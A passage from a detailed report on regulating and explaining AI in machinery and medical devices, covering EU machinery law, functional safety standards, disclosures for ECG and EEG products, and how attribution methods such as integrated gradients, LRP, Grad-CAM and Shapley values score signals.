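The European Commission has not settled the question. It is preparing a guide to the regulation, and by November 2025 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) had a 41-member subgroup working on AI safety functions and software as a safety component. Participants at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) agreed in April that cyber-safety and AI should remain the guide's main focus.

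The text on AI has nevertheless fallen behind the other chapters. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running news page from a vendor of compliance software, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering seat restraints, vibration, overhead power lines, and protection against corruption of software and data. The last of these explains parts of section 1.2.1, but not the part on decision records. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding.

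### From Section A to Section B

Under the original AI Act, machinery was in Section A of Annex I, so Articles 13 and 14, on interpretable output and human oversight, would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. The European Union moved machinery to Section B in July 2026. The reason given in the preamble to the amending regulation is that applying both the AI Act and machinery law to the same machine might lead to overlaps, and that the sector needed a simpler framework.

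The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but the duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to the regulation's Annex III through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the legislators, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Machinery should therefore get its own versions of Articles 13 and 14, worded by the Commission, with a level of protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act.

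The dispute over frozen models also affects these duties. As with medical devices, AI that serves as a safety component in a machine is high-risk only if a third party has to assess the product. On the narrow reading, a frozen network does not trigger that assessment, so it would fall outside the new rules on transparency and oversight unless the machine needs an assessment for another reason.

Until the EU has harmonised standards on AI for machinery, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them will count as meeting Annex III's requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". This is of limited help for now, because most of the AI Act standards are unfinished and the Commission has yet to write those Annex III requirements.

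Zoder reports efforts to postpone the assessment procedures for the two machine-learning categories by at least 24 months. According to IBF Solutions, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called on the EU not to postpone the machinery law's provisions on AI and cybersecurity. It argued that the hazards of remote access to machines had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies that had done nothing since the new rules were announced would also do nothing if given more time.

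That argument is about postponement, but the change of section creates a similar problem for workers, because duties that legislators had already agreed now depend on a text that does not exist. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French body that follows occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

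### Two definitions of a safety component

The July 2026 regulation also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts as having a safety function if its purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. Under Recital 7, the provider determines this purpose. The recital excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, and being part of a regulated machine is not enough on its own to qualify.

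The recital is narrower than the article it explains. Under the article, a component also qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The machinery law instead requires both that the part have a safety function and that its failure endanger people. Danger to property alone is not enough. Software that comes built into the machine does not qualify either, which is why Annex I has a separate category for embedded systems.

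### A model that schedules repairs

Suppose a network reads the vibration of a motor on a packaging line and flags a worn bearing, and a planner books the repair for the weekend. This use clearly fits under service efficiency in Recital 7, although the recital does not mention predictive maintenance. The network cannot stop the line and carries out no protective measure, so under the machinery law it has no safety function and is not a safety component. Nobody outside the company has to assess it, and the requirements to keep decision records and communicate "why" do not cover it. The network could rely entirely on a recording artifact without breaching any of the provisions on machine learning.

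The answer is less clear if the same network monitors the gearbox of a hoist and the factory stops its monthly inspections because the network seems reliable. A missed fault could then cause a load to fall on someone. That might bring the network under the failure clause in the AI Act's definition, though its seller could reply that a missed warning only leaves the hoist as it was. Under the machinery law, it would still matter whether anyone designed or intended the network as protection. If the hoist manufacturer relies on the network in its risk assessment to prevent a falling load, then someone probably did, even if the brochure calls it a maintenance tool.

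### A model that stops a press

Suppose a worker loads a metal press by hand, and a neural network monitors vibration from the press's brake. When the signal suggests that the brake may not stop the press in time, the network halts the machine. The network is meant to prevent injury, so it has a safety function under both laws.

If the network keeps learning in use, Part A applies. Point 5 covers it if its maker sells it separately, and point 6 covers it if it comes built into the press. A notified body must assess it, and the system must keep its decision records for a year. The operator may also be entitled to some account of what the press is doing and why, though it is not certain that an emergency stop counts as a "planned action". If an account is required, a message such as "stopped: brake wear suspected" would probably suffice.

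If the network is frozen, the reading of "self-evolving" matters less for these presses, because they are already in Part B of Annex I. The list covers manually loaded presses for cold metalworking whose moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres at more than 30 millimetres per second. At its April 2026 meeting, the European Commission confirmed that manufacturers can assess their own Part B machines only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard yet covers AI under the Machinery Regulation, so a press that depends on a neural network for safety will probably need a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters more for machines outside Annex I, such as an ordinary conveyor, because the manufacturer could assess the machine alone if a frozen network does not count as self-evolving.

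The manufacturer could also avoid giving the network this role. A conventional monitor can measure the press's stopping time on each stroke and block the next stroke if that time is too long. The monitor would then provide the protection, and the network would be a maintenance tool again, used only to warn of wear a few weeks earlier.

### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard, grades safety functions in four integrity levels. At level 3, a function in frequent or continuous use must average fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per ten million hours of operation (about 1,100 years). Software doesn't wear out, so the standard controls software faults through the development process, which must include written requirements, a design that reviewers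 can trace back to them, and tests.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists simplicity, understandability and predictable behaviour among the properties of good software design, but it has no requirement called explainability. A large neural network does poorly on the first two properties. Its parameters do not correspond to written requirements, so a reviewer can't trace them one by one. The edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Engineers sometimes cite this advice as a ban on AI, but it doesn't cover a fixed network that reads a sensor.

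Manufacturers must be able to assess the risks of their products, but *Sichere Maschinen* (2021) points out that designers of neural networks often cannot explain satisfactorily, even afterwards, why a system behaved as it did.

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 directly addresses AI, and IBF Solutions presents it as the first groundwork on the subject. The report treats transparency and explainability as properties that affect risk. It also sorts AI technology into technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods to reach the same assurance, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. Besides explanation, sources of assurance include testing and a simpler supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits, like the stopping-time monitor on the press.

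A technical report provides information but is not binding. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Compliance with it would create a presumption of conformity with EU law only if the EU cited it as a harmonised standard. For machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5 of 2021 deals with machine learning in risk assessment, and IBF Solutions reports that its contents have gone into the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety.

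### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) places duties mainly on employers, and its machine-guarding rules address what a safeguard must achieve but not how to explain its decisions.

OSHA's standard for mechanical power presses requires that if a device that senses a worker's hand fails internally, the press must still be able to stop, and it must not begin another stroke until someone has corrected the failure. The device must also be at least 63 inches from the danger point for each second the press takes to stop, so a press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs 12.6 inches. An inspector can check this by measuring the stopping time and the distance, without knowing how the device recognises a hand.

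## What deployed products show their users

Medical device law does not require heat maps. Of six ECG and EEG products whose documents describe the display, only one, a heart attack detector, shows heat maps. The other five give a verdict or label the recording. For US products, the main public record is usually the 510(k) summary, which the manufacturer writes and the FDA publishes with its clearance letter. Manufacturers' websites, which are advertising, show more of the display.

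### A verdict and nothing else

The left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is the share of the left ventricle's blood that is pumped out with each beat. Doctors normally measure it by ultrasound. Anumana sells software that uses a ten-second ECG to detect whether the fraction is 40% or lower. According to the FDA's (2025) summary, the software has no screen of its own and sends one of three messages to the hospital's record system: "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" or "Error".

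Anumana's software shows clinicians the same message for a patient just past the threshold for low ejection fraction as for one far beyond it. Clinicians can't check the message against the waveform, because there is no standard ECG criterion for a low ejection fraction. Anumana tells them that a positive result may call for further evaluation, and that a negative result should not rule out the condition in a high-risk patient. An ultrasound will reveal a false positive, but a false negative may go unnoticed unless the clinician already suspects a problem.

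Newer products, such as Tempus ECG-PH, also give a binary output. Tempus ECG-PH looks for signs of high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and doctors should interpret its result together with the original ECG, the patient's symptoms and other tests (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*).

Anumana's 2025 application mainly sought to add ECG machines from the Philips PageWriter series. The evidence in the summary consists of software and labelling checks, with no new patient recordings. A network that had learned some trait of the older machines might fail on the new ones. Nothing in the summary suggests that this network has that problem, and the full application may contain more evidence, but a clinician reading "Not Detected" cannot tell whether it does.

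### Labels that a technician can check

iRhythm's ZEUS software analyses recordings from the company's Zio heart monitors. In the summary published by the FDA (2026), a deep learning module labels individual beats and 14 rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation or a pause of more than three seconds. It also marks artifacts. Cardiac technicians can then edit the labels before a doctor receives a report with preliminary findings. The software is not intended for arrhythmias that need an urgent response, so there is time for this review.

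These labels show how the network classified a stretch of signal, but not which features produced the classification, so they are not attributions. They are still useful, because a technician who sees "atrial fibrillation" can check the signal for missing P waves and irregular beats without knowing anything about the network. If the network has mislabeled muscle noise, the technician can remove the label.

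Technicians' review is less likely to catch what the software missed. A day's recording contains about 100,000 heartbeats, so technicians presumably concentrate on what the software flagged, and an arrhythmia that the network labelled as artifact could get little attention. Technicians will also approve a correct label that the network produced for a bad reason, so the problem will stay hidden until recording conditions change.

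### A heat map for blocked arteries

Queen of Hearts, a neural model in the PMcardio app, looks for ECG signs that a clot has blocked an artery supplying the heart. Doctors try to reopen such an artery within a couple of hours. The usual sign is a raised ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, but many blockages do not raise it enough to meet the standard criteria. The model looks for these cases too. In September 2026, its maker, Powerful Medical (2026), announced that the FDA had authorised it through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market.

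Powerful Medical's Queen of Hearts model gives a confidence score for each type of finding. An example in *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* shows 88% for a pattern equivalent to the standard sign of a blocked artery and 5% for another high-risk type of heart attack.

Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025) describes a heat map that is available only on certain subscription plans. After an alert, the user can press a button labelled "Show explainability". The app then shades each ECG lead in blue, with darker shading on the parts that influenced the prediction more. It also gives each lead an influence score, which it calculates by removing that lead and measuring how the prediction changes.

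The lead scores are easy to misread because some of the twelve leads repeat information from others. Lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, and three further leads are also combinations of leads I and II. Even if a network uses the information in lead III, removing that lead may barely change its output, since leads I and II still contain the same information. Powerful Medical tells users that a missing score suggests "minimal or no effect". Removing the lead may indeed have little effect, but this does not show that the model did not use the signs visible in it.

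The company also says the shading draws attention to features such as raised ST segments. But the shading shows only a location, so the doctor has to guess what the model responded to there, as with a highlighted QRS complex.

It is unclear whether doctors get a heat map when the model finds nothing. The company promises a map for every positive case in one caption on its page and for every case in another. If only positive cases have maps, they cannot help a doctor who suspects that the model has missed a blockage. Features also vary by region, so US users may not have the heat maps.

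Powerful Medical reports 68% fewer false alerts for the standard type of heart attack and a 34% shorter time from ECG to treatment with PMcardio at a heart centre in Aalst, Belgium. These results are for the whole product, and the company does not compare doctors who had the heat map with doctors who had only the score. Its largest randomised trial, DIFOCCULT-3, will not make that comparison either. The trial has 6,000 patients and compares a newer way of classifying heart attacks, supported by the model, with the traditional one. Any benefit could come from the new classification or the model's accuracy, even if the heat map contributed nothing.

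Powerful Medical says the feature builds trust and confidence. The effect on patients depends on whether doctors also become better at spotting the model's mistakes.

### A seizure alarm at the bedside

Status epilepticus is a prolonged or repeated seizure that needs rapid treatment, and in some patients only an EEG reveals it. Ceribell sells a ten-electrode EEG headband, along with machine learning software that monitors the recording. Its 2021 brochure, *Rapid Response EEG*, shows the bedside alert, "Continuous seizures detected at 7:40pm", above an OK button.

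Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Monitor, for which the FDA published a summary in 2023, also gives a binary output. The software first detects seizures, then uses these detections to decide whether the patient has status epilepticus. The second step is much easier to explain than the first because status epilepticus has a clinical definition, which is at least 10 continuous minutes of seizure, or seizures during at least 20% of any 60-minute period.

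Bedside staff can also see the seizure burden, the percentage of time that the EEG shows seizure activity. This helps them relate an alarm to the definition, but they cannot tell from it whether the software mistook a patient's movements for a seizure. Specialists are better placed to notice such a mistake. Ceribell's *AI-Driven Brain Monitoring for Rapid and Informed Neurologic Care* describes a remote display of the EEG itself, with marks already on it. But the 2023 summary puts the usual wait for a neurologist's reading at 12 to 24 hours, and the alarm is meant to let the bedside team start treatment sooner.

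Ceribell tested the monitor on recordings from 350 adults at six hospitals. The test included every adult recorded with the company's device in a one-year period, so the data should contain the artifacts of ordinary use. Neurologists identified status epilepticus in 10 patients by majority vote. The software detected all 10 and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 340, so only 10 of its 31 alarms were strictly correct.

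Of the 21 patients with false alarms, 19 had seizures or other epileptic activity, for which the medication might still have helped. The other two had neither. Artifacts could explain their alarms, but the summary does not give a cause. Ceribell considers the overall risk of a false alarm low but acknowledges that the drugs can over-sedate a patient.

The perfect detection rate is uncertain because it comes from only 10 positive patients. One standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%. Ceribell also reports an interval of 100% to 100% from bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws cases from the same data. That interval is uninformative because redrawing from ten successes can never produce a failure. The company acknowledges the method's limits in so small a sample.

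### Marks and percentages on an EEG

autoSCORE, from the Norwegian company Holberg EEG, helps neurologists read recordings after the fact. According to its summary, published by the FDA, a convolutional network finds spikes and other abnormalities, and the hospital's EEG viewer marks them on the trace. Each mark has a type and a probability, and so does the recording as a whole. Two older products in the same summary, encevis and Persyst 13, mark spikes without assigning such probabilities. autoSCORE's users must review the EEG and reach their own conclusion.

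As with the ZEUS labels, an expert can check a marked spike by looking at it. The display may also influence the order in which the expert looks. Natus offers the autoSCORE software with its EEG viewer, and its *autoSCORE™ AI-powered EEG Analysis* describes a coloured indicator that summarises each recording before anyone opens it. Readers can then jump between segments by type and probability. This saves time, but a reader who goes from mark to mark may never look closely at an unmarked abnormality.

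Natus' *autoSCORE FAQs* tells users that the higher the percentage, the more they can trust a finding. This holds only if the percentages are well calibrated on recordings like the user's, so that about nine in ten findings marked 90% are correct. A network that has learned to respond to an artifact may give its highest percentages where the artifact is strongest.

The marks also leave out part of the input. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, lists the patient's age and gender among the inputs to autoSCORE, along with the EEG and the electrode labels. If a patient's age raised the probability that autoSCORE assigned to an abnormality, the marks on the EEG would not show this.

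### What the summaries disclose

To judge whether a network might rely on recording conditions, a hospital needs to know where the training data came from and how the manufacturer tested the network. The summaries differ widely in the information they give on both.

| Product and summary | Training data | Tests on patient recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Anumana low ejection fraction, 2025 | "Positive and control cohorts" | None described for this version |
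| iRhythm ZEUS, 2026 | Not described | No clinical testing and no accuracy figures |
| Ceribell Status Epilepticus Monitor, 2023 | Not described | 350 patients from six hospitals |
| autoSCORE | "A large training dataset", in the device description | Four sets of EEGs, with 4,850, 1,315, 100 and 58 recordings |

Anumana disclosed more in its earlier application. According to the summary the FDA (2023) published for the first version, the training data came from a Mayo Clinic database. Anumana paired each patient's ECG with an ultrasound taken within two weeks of it and used the measured ejection fraction to classify the patient as positive or negative. Patients with and without the condition came from the same database, which avoids the most obvious flaw in the Chagas collections. Recording conditions could still differ between the two groups, for example if sicker patients were more likely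 to have their ECGs recorded on a ward than in an outpatient clinic.

The summary gives hospitals no accuracy figures for ZEUS, which is a notable gap because the software uses a new version of its network for complete recordings. iRhythm has probably measured the accuracy, since it reports that the software meets a recognised standard for testing and reporting the performance of rhythm algorithms.

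Ceribell lists the ages and sexes of its test patients but gives accuracy only for the whole group. Separate detection rates for men and women would have meant little with 10 positive patients. Comparing false alarm rates would have been more informative because there were 340 patients to draw on.

Four summaries are too few to estimate how often manufacturers leave out such details. Even a complete summary could show only what the manufacturer displays, tests and discloses. To find out whether a display improves decisions, researchers have to compare clinicians who have it with those who do not.

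Manufacturers must also report certain adverse events to the FDA after a product goes on sale. Such a report could document that a loose electrode triggered an alarm and a patient received unnecessary treatment, but only if someone investigated and recognised the cause. Staff who simply silence a false alarm may have no reason to report it. The reports also omit the total number of alarms, so a false alarm rate cannot be calculated from them.

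### Products for maintenance

Less public information is available about software that only schedules repairs. EU machinery law does not require an outside body to assess it, so no clearance process produces a public summary. Outsiders learn what an engineer sees beside a warning about a compressor or a wind turbine only if the vendor, the customer or a research partner describes it, and all of them have more reason to publish successes than failures.

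Warnings are often easier to check in a factory than in a hospital, because a mechanic can open the machine and see whether the bearing is worn. A useful field report would count the warnings, the faults mechanics confirmed and the breakdowns that came without warning. It would also describe what was on the engineer's screen, since mechanics could confirm a high share of an accurate model's warnings even if nobody read its explanations.

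## How attribution methods score a signal

An attribution method divides a model's output among the parts of its input. There are several rules for doing this, and they can produce different heat maps for the same model and the same ECG. A small made-up model shows why. Let $a$ be the strength of the QRS complexes in a recording and $h$ the strength of the mains hum, and let the model's score for disease be

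$$f = 0.3a + 0.7h + 0.5ah.$$

For a recording with $a = h = 1$, the score is 1.5. The QRS complexes contribute 0.3 and the hum contributes 0.7. The remaining 0.5 arises only when both are present, so any way of dividing it between them is a convention.

Many methods produce what Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call an additive explanation:

$$f(x) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i.$$

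Here $\phi_0$ is the output for some reference input and $\phi_i$ is the attribution for feature $i$, which could be a sample, a lead or a frequency. The methods differ in how they calculate $\phi_i$ and which reference input they use.

### Gradient times input

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly. The user runs the network on the signal, obtains the gradients for all input values in a single backward pass, and multiplies each by its input value:

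$$\phi_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

This method takes one forward and one backward pass, which is about the least computation an attribution can need. It is exact for a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. In the example, the gradient is $0.3 + 0.5h = 0.8$ for the QRS complexes and $0.7 + 0.5a = 1.2$ for the hum. The attributions add up to 2.0, although the score is only 1.5, because the method counts the shared 0.5 twice.

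Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives the same two numbers here. PMcardio calculates its lead scores by removing leads, so those scores need not add up to the model's output either.

The method also fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no attribution even though it produced the entire output. Strong hum could push an ECG model into such a flat region, and the map would then give the hum little or no attribution.

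### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of a signal, and changes it into the actual recording in small, equal steps. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each input value:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

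With a baseline of zero, $a$ and $h$ both equal $t$ along the path. The gradient for the QRS complexes rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and averages 0.55, and the gradient for the hum rises from 0.7 to 1.2 and averages 0.95. The two averages add up to 1.5.

Integrated gradients is defined so that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the recording and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. It also gives identical attributions for two networks that always produce identical outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, with each step requiring another gradient calculation. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off.

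They also argued that their method is the natural choice among methods that follow a path from baseline to input. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, other researchers have since found counterexamples to the claims of uniqueness. The two offer four other sets of conditions that single out the method. But such results concern how to divide the credit once someone has chosen a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more:

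| Baseline | QRS attribution | Hum attribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither QRS nor hum ($a = 0$, $h = 0$) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Hum only ($a = 0$, $h = 1$) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| QRS only ($a = 1$, $h = 0$) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the baseline already contains the hum, the hum disappears from the attribution map. The calculation is still correct, because it covers only the 0.8 difference between this recording's score and the score for hum alone, and the hum doesn't contribute to that difference. But a cardiologist who saw only the map would conclude that the model relies entirely on the heart signal.

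It is easy to accidentally choose a baseline, the reference input a signal is compared with, that hides something the model relies on. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, which contains no objects and should receive a score near zero from the model. A flat line is the closest equivalent for an ECG, but it means that the heart has no electrical activity, so a model may not treat it as neutral. A healthy patient's recording from the same hospital might be more sensible, but it would also contain that hospital's electrical hum, so the attribution could miss the model's reliance on the hum.

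A developer who already suspects the hum can make use of this by filtering the hum out of the recording and using the result as the baseline, as in the last row of the table. Kechris and colleagues note that their version of integrated gradients allows such baselines.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It first runs the network and stores the activity of every neuron, then starts from the output score and distributes it among the neurons of the layer below, repeating this until it reaches the input. If $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, usually its activity times the connecting weight, neuron $j$ receives

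$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k.$$

If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two sources, it would pass relevance of 0.75 and 0.25 back to them. Apart from constant terms in the network, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the attributions add up to the output.

LRP is fast because it needs only one backward pass. The 2020 review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* timed three methods on the image network VGG-16. LRP produced 204 explanations per second, integrated gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4.

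LRP can divide the same total in different ways, depending on the rule used. The review describes several rules for different kinds of layer, including one that gives more weight to positive contributions. In the example, the product $0.5ah$ needs its own rule. Splitting it equally gives 0.55 for the QRS complexes and 0.95 for the hum. Assigning all of it to the QRS complexes gives 0.8 and 0.7, which reverses their order but keeps the total at 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues also show that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that behave identically but have different internal structures.

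Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for images, uses the last convolutional layer instead of the input. For a signal, this layer typically contains a set of curves $A^k$, each of which traces how strongly one learned pattern is present over time. The method averages the gradient of the class score $y$ over the $T$ points of each curve to obtain a weight, adds up the weighted curves, and sets negative values to zero:

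$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_t}, \qquad L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_t\Big).$$

Grad-CAM produces a map, which the software stretches to the length of the recording. The method needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass. It is meant to show where the evidence for a particular class is, but its values do not add up to the model's score for that class, and it discards evidence against the class.

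Grad-CAM's map is also coarse. If the network shortens a recording of 5,000 samples by a factor of 32, the map has 156 points, each covering 64 milliseconds. It therefore cannot show a single cycle of 50 Hz hum, which lasts 20 milliseconds. If the network combines the twelve leads in its first layer, Grad-CAM also produces only one curve for all of them. Even so, *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) describes Grad-CAM as the most popular method for ECG models.

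### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. The method adds the features to an empty input one at a time and records how much each changes the output. The result depends on the order, so it averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

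where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the example, the QRS complexes add 0.3 if they come first and 0.8 if they come after the hum, which averages 0.55. The hum gets 0.95.

Integrated gradients gives these same values from a zero baseline, but it does not always agree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients from zero assigns the entire output to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

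Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features. If each of 12 leads is a feature, there are 4,096 combinations, which is manageable, but if each of 5,000 samples is a feature, the number of combinations has 1,506 digits.

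Software therefore approximates the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of feature combinations and fits a weighted regression to the outputs, while their Deep SHAP passes approximate values backwards through the layers. Both methods need substitute values for missing features and usually assume that features are independent. But some ECG leads repeat information from others, so replacing lead III alone creates a recording that no correctly working machine could produce, and the model's response to it may mean little.

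LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The software switches parts of the signal on and off at random, records the outputs, and chooses the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,$$

where the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for variants $z$ that are closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. LIME works with any model, but it needs thousands of runs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reported about ten minutes for one prediction by an image network. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, list applications to rolling bearings, chillers and solar panels.

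LIME can only explain a model in terms of the parts the user defines. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain the label. Similarly, if an ECG with hum throughout is divided into ten one-second blocks, blanking one block removes only a tenth of the hum, and the model's output may barely change.

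### From time to frequency

Even correct attributions can mislead when a heat map spreads them over time. Suppose the recording in the example lasts ten seconds at 500 samples per second and contains ten QRS complexes of 0.1 seconds each. If the method spreads each attribution evenly, the hum's 0.95 is divided among all 5,000 samples, or 0.00019 per sample, while the QRS complexes' 0.55 is divided among only 500, or 0.0011 per sample. The QRS samples also contain the hum, so each gets a total of 0.00129, about seven times as much as the samples around it. The heat map would show ten bright QRS complexes on a faint background, although the hum contributed more to the score.

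Attribution over frequencies solves this particular problem. Ten seconds of signal give a resolution of 0.1 Hz, so steady hum occupies a single step at 50 Hz, which would receive the entire 0.95. If the 0.55 for the QRS complexes were spread evenly over the 400 steps below 40 Hz, each would receive about 0.0014, and the line at 50 Hz would be almost 700 times as bright as any of them.

Vielhaben and colleagues use virtual inspection layers to score the frequencies in a signal when the network takes samples over time as its input. They convert the signal to frequencies and add a layer before the network to convert it back. The network receives the same signal as before, so its output doesn't change and it needs no retraining. An attribution method can score the frequencies because they are now the input to the added layer.

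Combined with LRP, this method is called DFT-LRP, after the discrete Fourier transform. The transform writes each sample $x_n$ of a recording with $N$ samples as a sum of waves, $x_n = \sum_k c_{k,n}$, where $c_{k,n}$ is the part that comes from frequency $k$. If that frequency has amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, then

$$c_{k,n} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big), \qquad R_k = \sum_n \frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n}\,R_n.$$

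The method thus distributes each sample's relevance $R_n$ among the frequencies in proportion to their contributions, and the total does not change. This requires one extra layer. A variant divides the signal into short windows to show both time and frequency, but short windows blur the frequencies. A 0.1-second window has a resolution of only 10 Hz, barely enough to distinguish 50 Hz mains hum from 60 Hz mains hum.

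Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether the method exposes an artifact they had planted. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise only to the zeros. The network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. The attribution over time hinted at the shortcut only slightly, with some relevance in the silence before and after the word. The attribution over frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

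Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that sorts single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the relevance map over time suggested that the network used the QRS complex, but the map over frequencies gave much of the relevance to frequency zero, which represents the signal's average value. That component ranked highest in 44.3% of the test beats, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on the average instead of the features cardiologists use.

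The evidence for this second shortcut is weaker because it comes only from the attribution maps. LRP in effect uses zero as its reference, so an offset that all beats share can receive a large attribution without helping the network tell them apart. Removing the average from each beat and running the network again would help show whether the network relies on the offset.

*Explanation Space* (2024) criticises the inspection layer as needlessly complex and says it works only with LRP. The second objection seems mistaken, since Vielhaben and colleagues also used the layer with integrated gradients and gradient times input.

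Kechris and colleagues calculate integrated gradients directly over frequencies or other components, which requires an extra conversion at every step. They applied this to a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. In one recording, the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the attribution was concentrated at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, the estimate was off by about 27 beats per minute, and the attribution fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. For a seizure detector, they first separated the EEG into 19 statistically independent sources. The source with most of the epileptic activity received the largest attribution, while those with muscle artifacts received none. They warn that a poorly chosen set of components can produce a tidy but misleading map.

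Engineers already know which frequencies indicate a bearing fault. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) applies attribution to the spectrum of the signal's envelope, where a pit in the outer ring of the bearing described earlier should produce peaks at 108, 216 and 324 Hz. An engineer can compare the attribution map directly with these frequencies. The method keeps the fine detail of the ringing under the envelope fixed, so the map cannot show whether the model relies on that detail.

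### Combining maps from many recordings

A single map also contains variation unrelated to the model's general behaviour. In the hum example, suppose the attribution for each sample varies randomly from beat to beat with a standard deviation of 0.002. The hum's 0.00019 per sample would then be too small to see in one map. Averaging the maps of 2,500 beats would reduce the standard deviation to 0.00004, if the variation is independent between beats. The hum would then appear as a raised level between heartbeats, where there should be no attribution if the model used only the QRS complex.

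Heartbeats do not occur at the same position in every recording, so the maps have to be aligned first. In *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, Jones, Deligianni and Dalton (2022) divided each beat into 0.1-second segments, working outwards from the R peak, the tip of the QRS complex. They averaged the attribution within each segment, then took the median across all beats of the same type. They argue that such summaries can reveal confounding variables that are hard to find by inspecting one ECG at a time.

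Wagner and colleagues cut out each beat from 300 milliseconds before the R peak to 500 milliseconds after it. They used a separate network to label the parts of the beat, so they could report the attribution for each part in each lead. For every diagnosis, they combined the 100 recordings with the strongest predictions. For old infarctions at the front of the heart, the attribution for both diagnostic networks was concentrated in leads V1 and V2, in line with clinical criteria.

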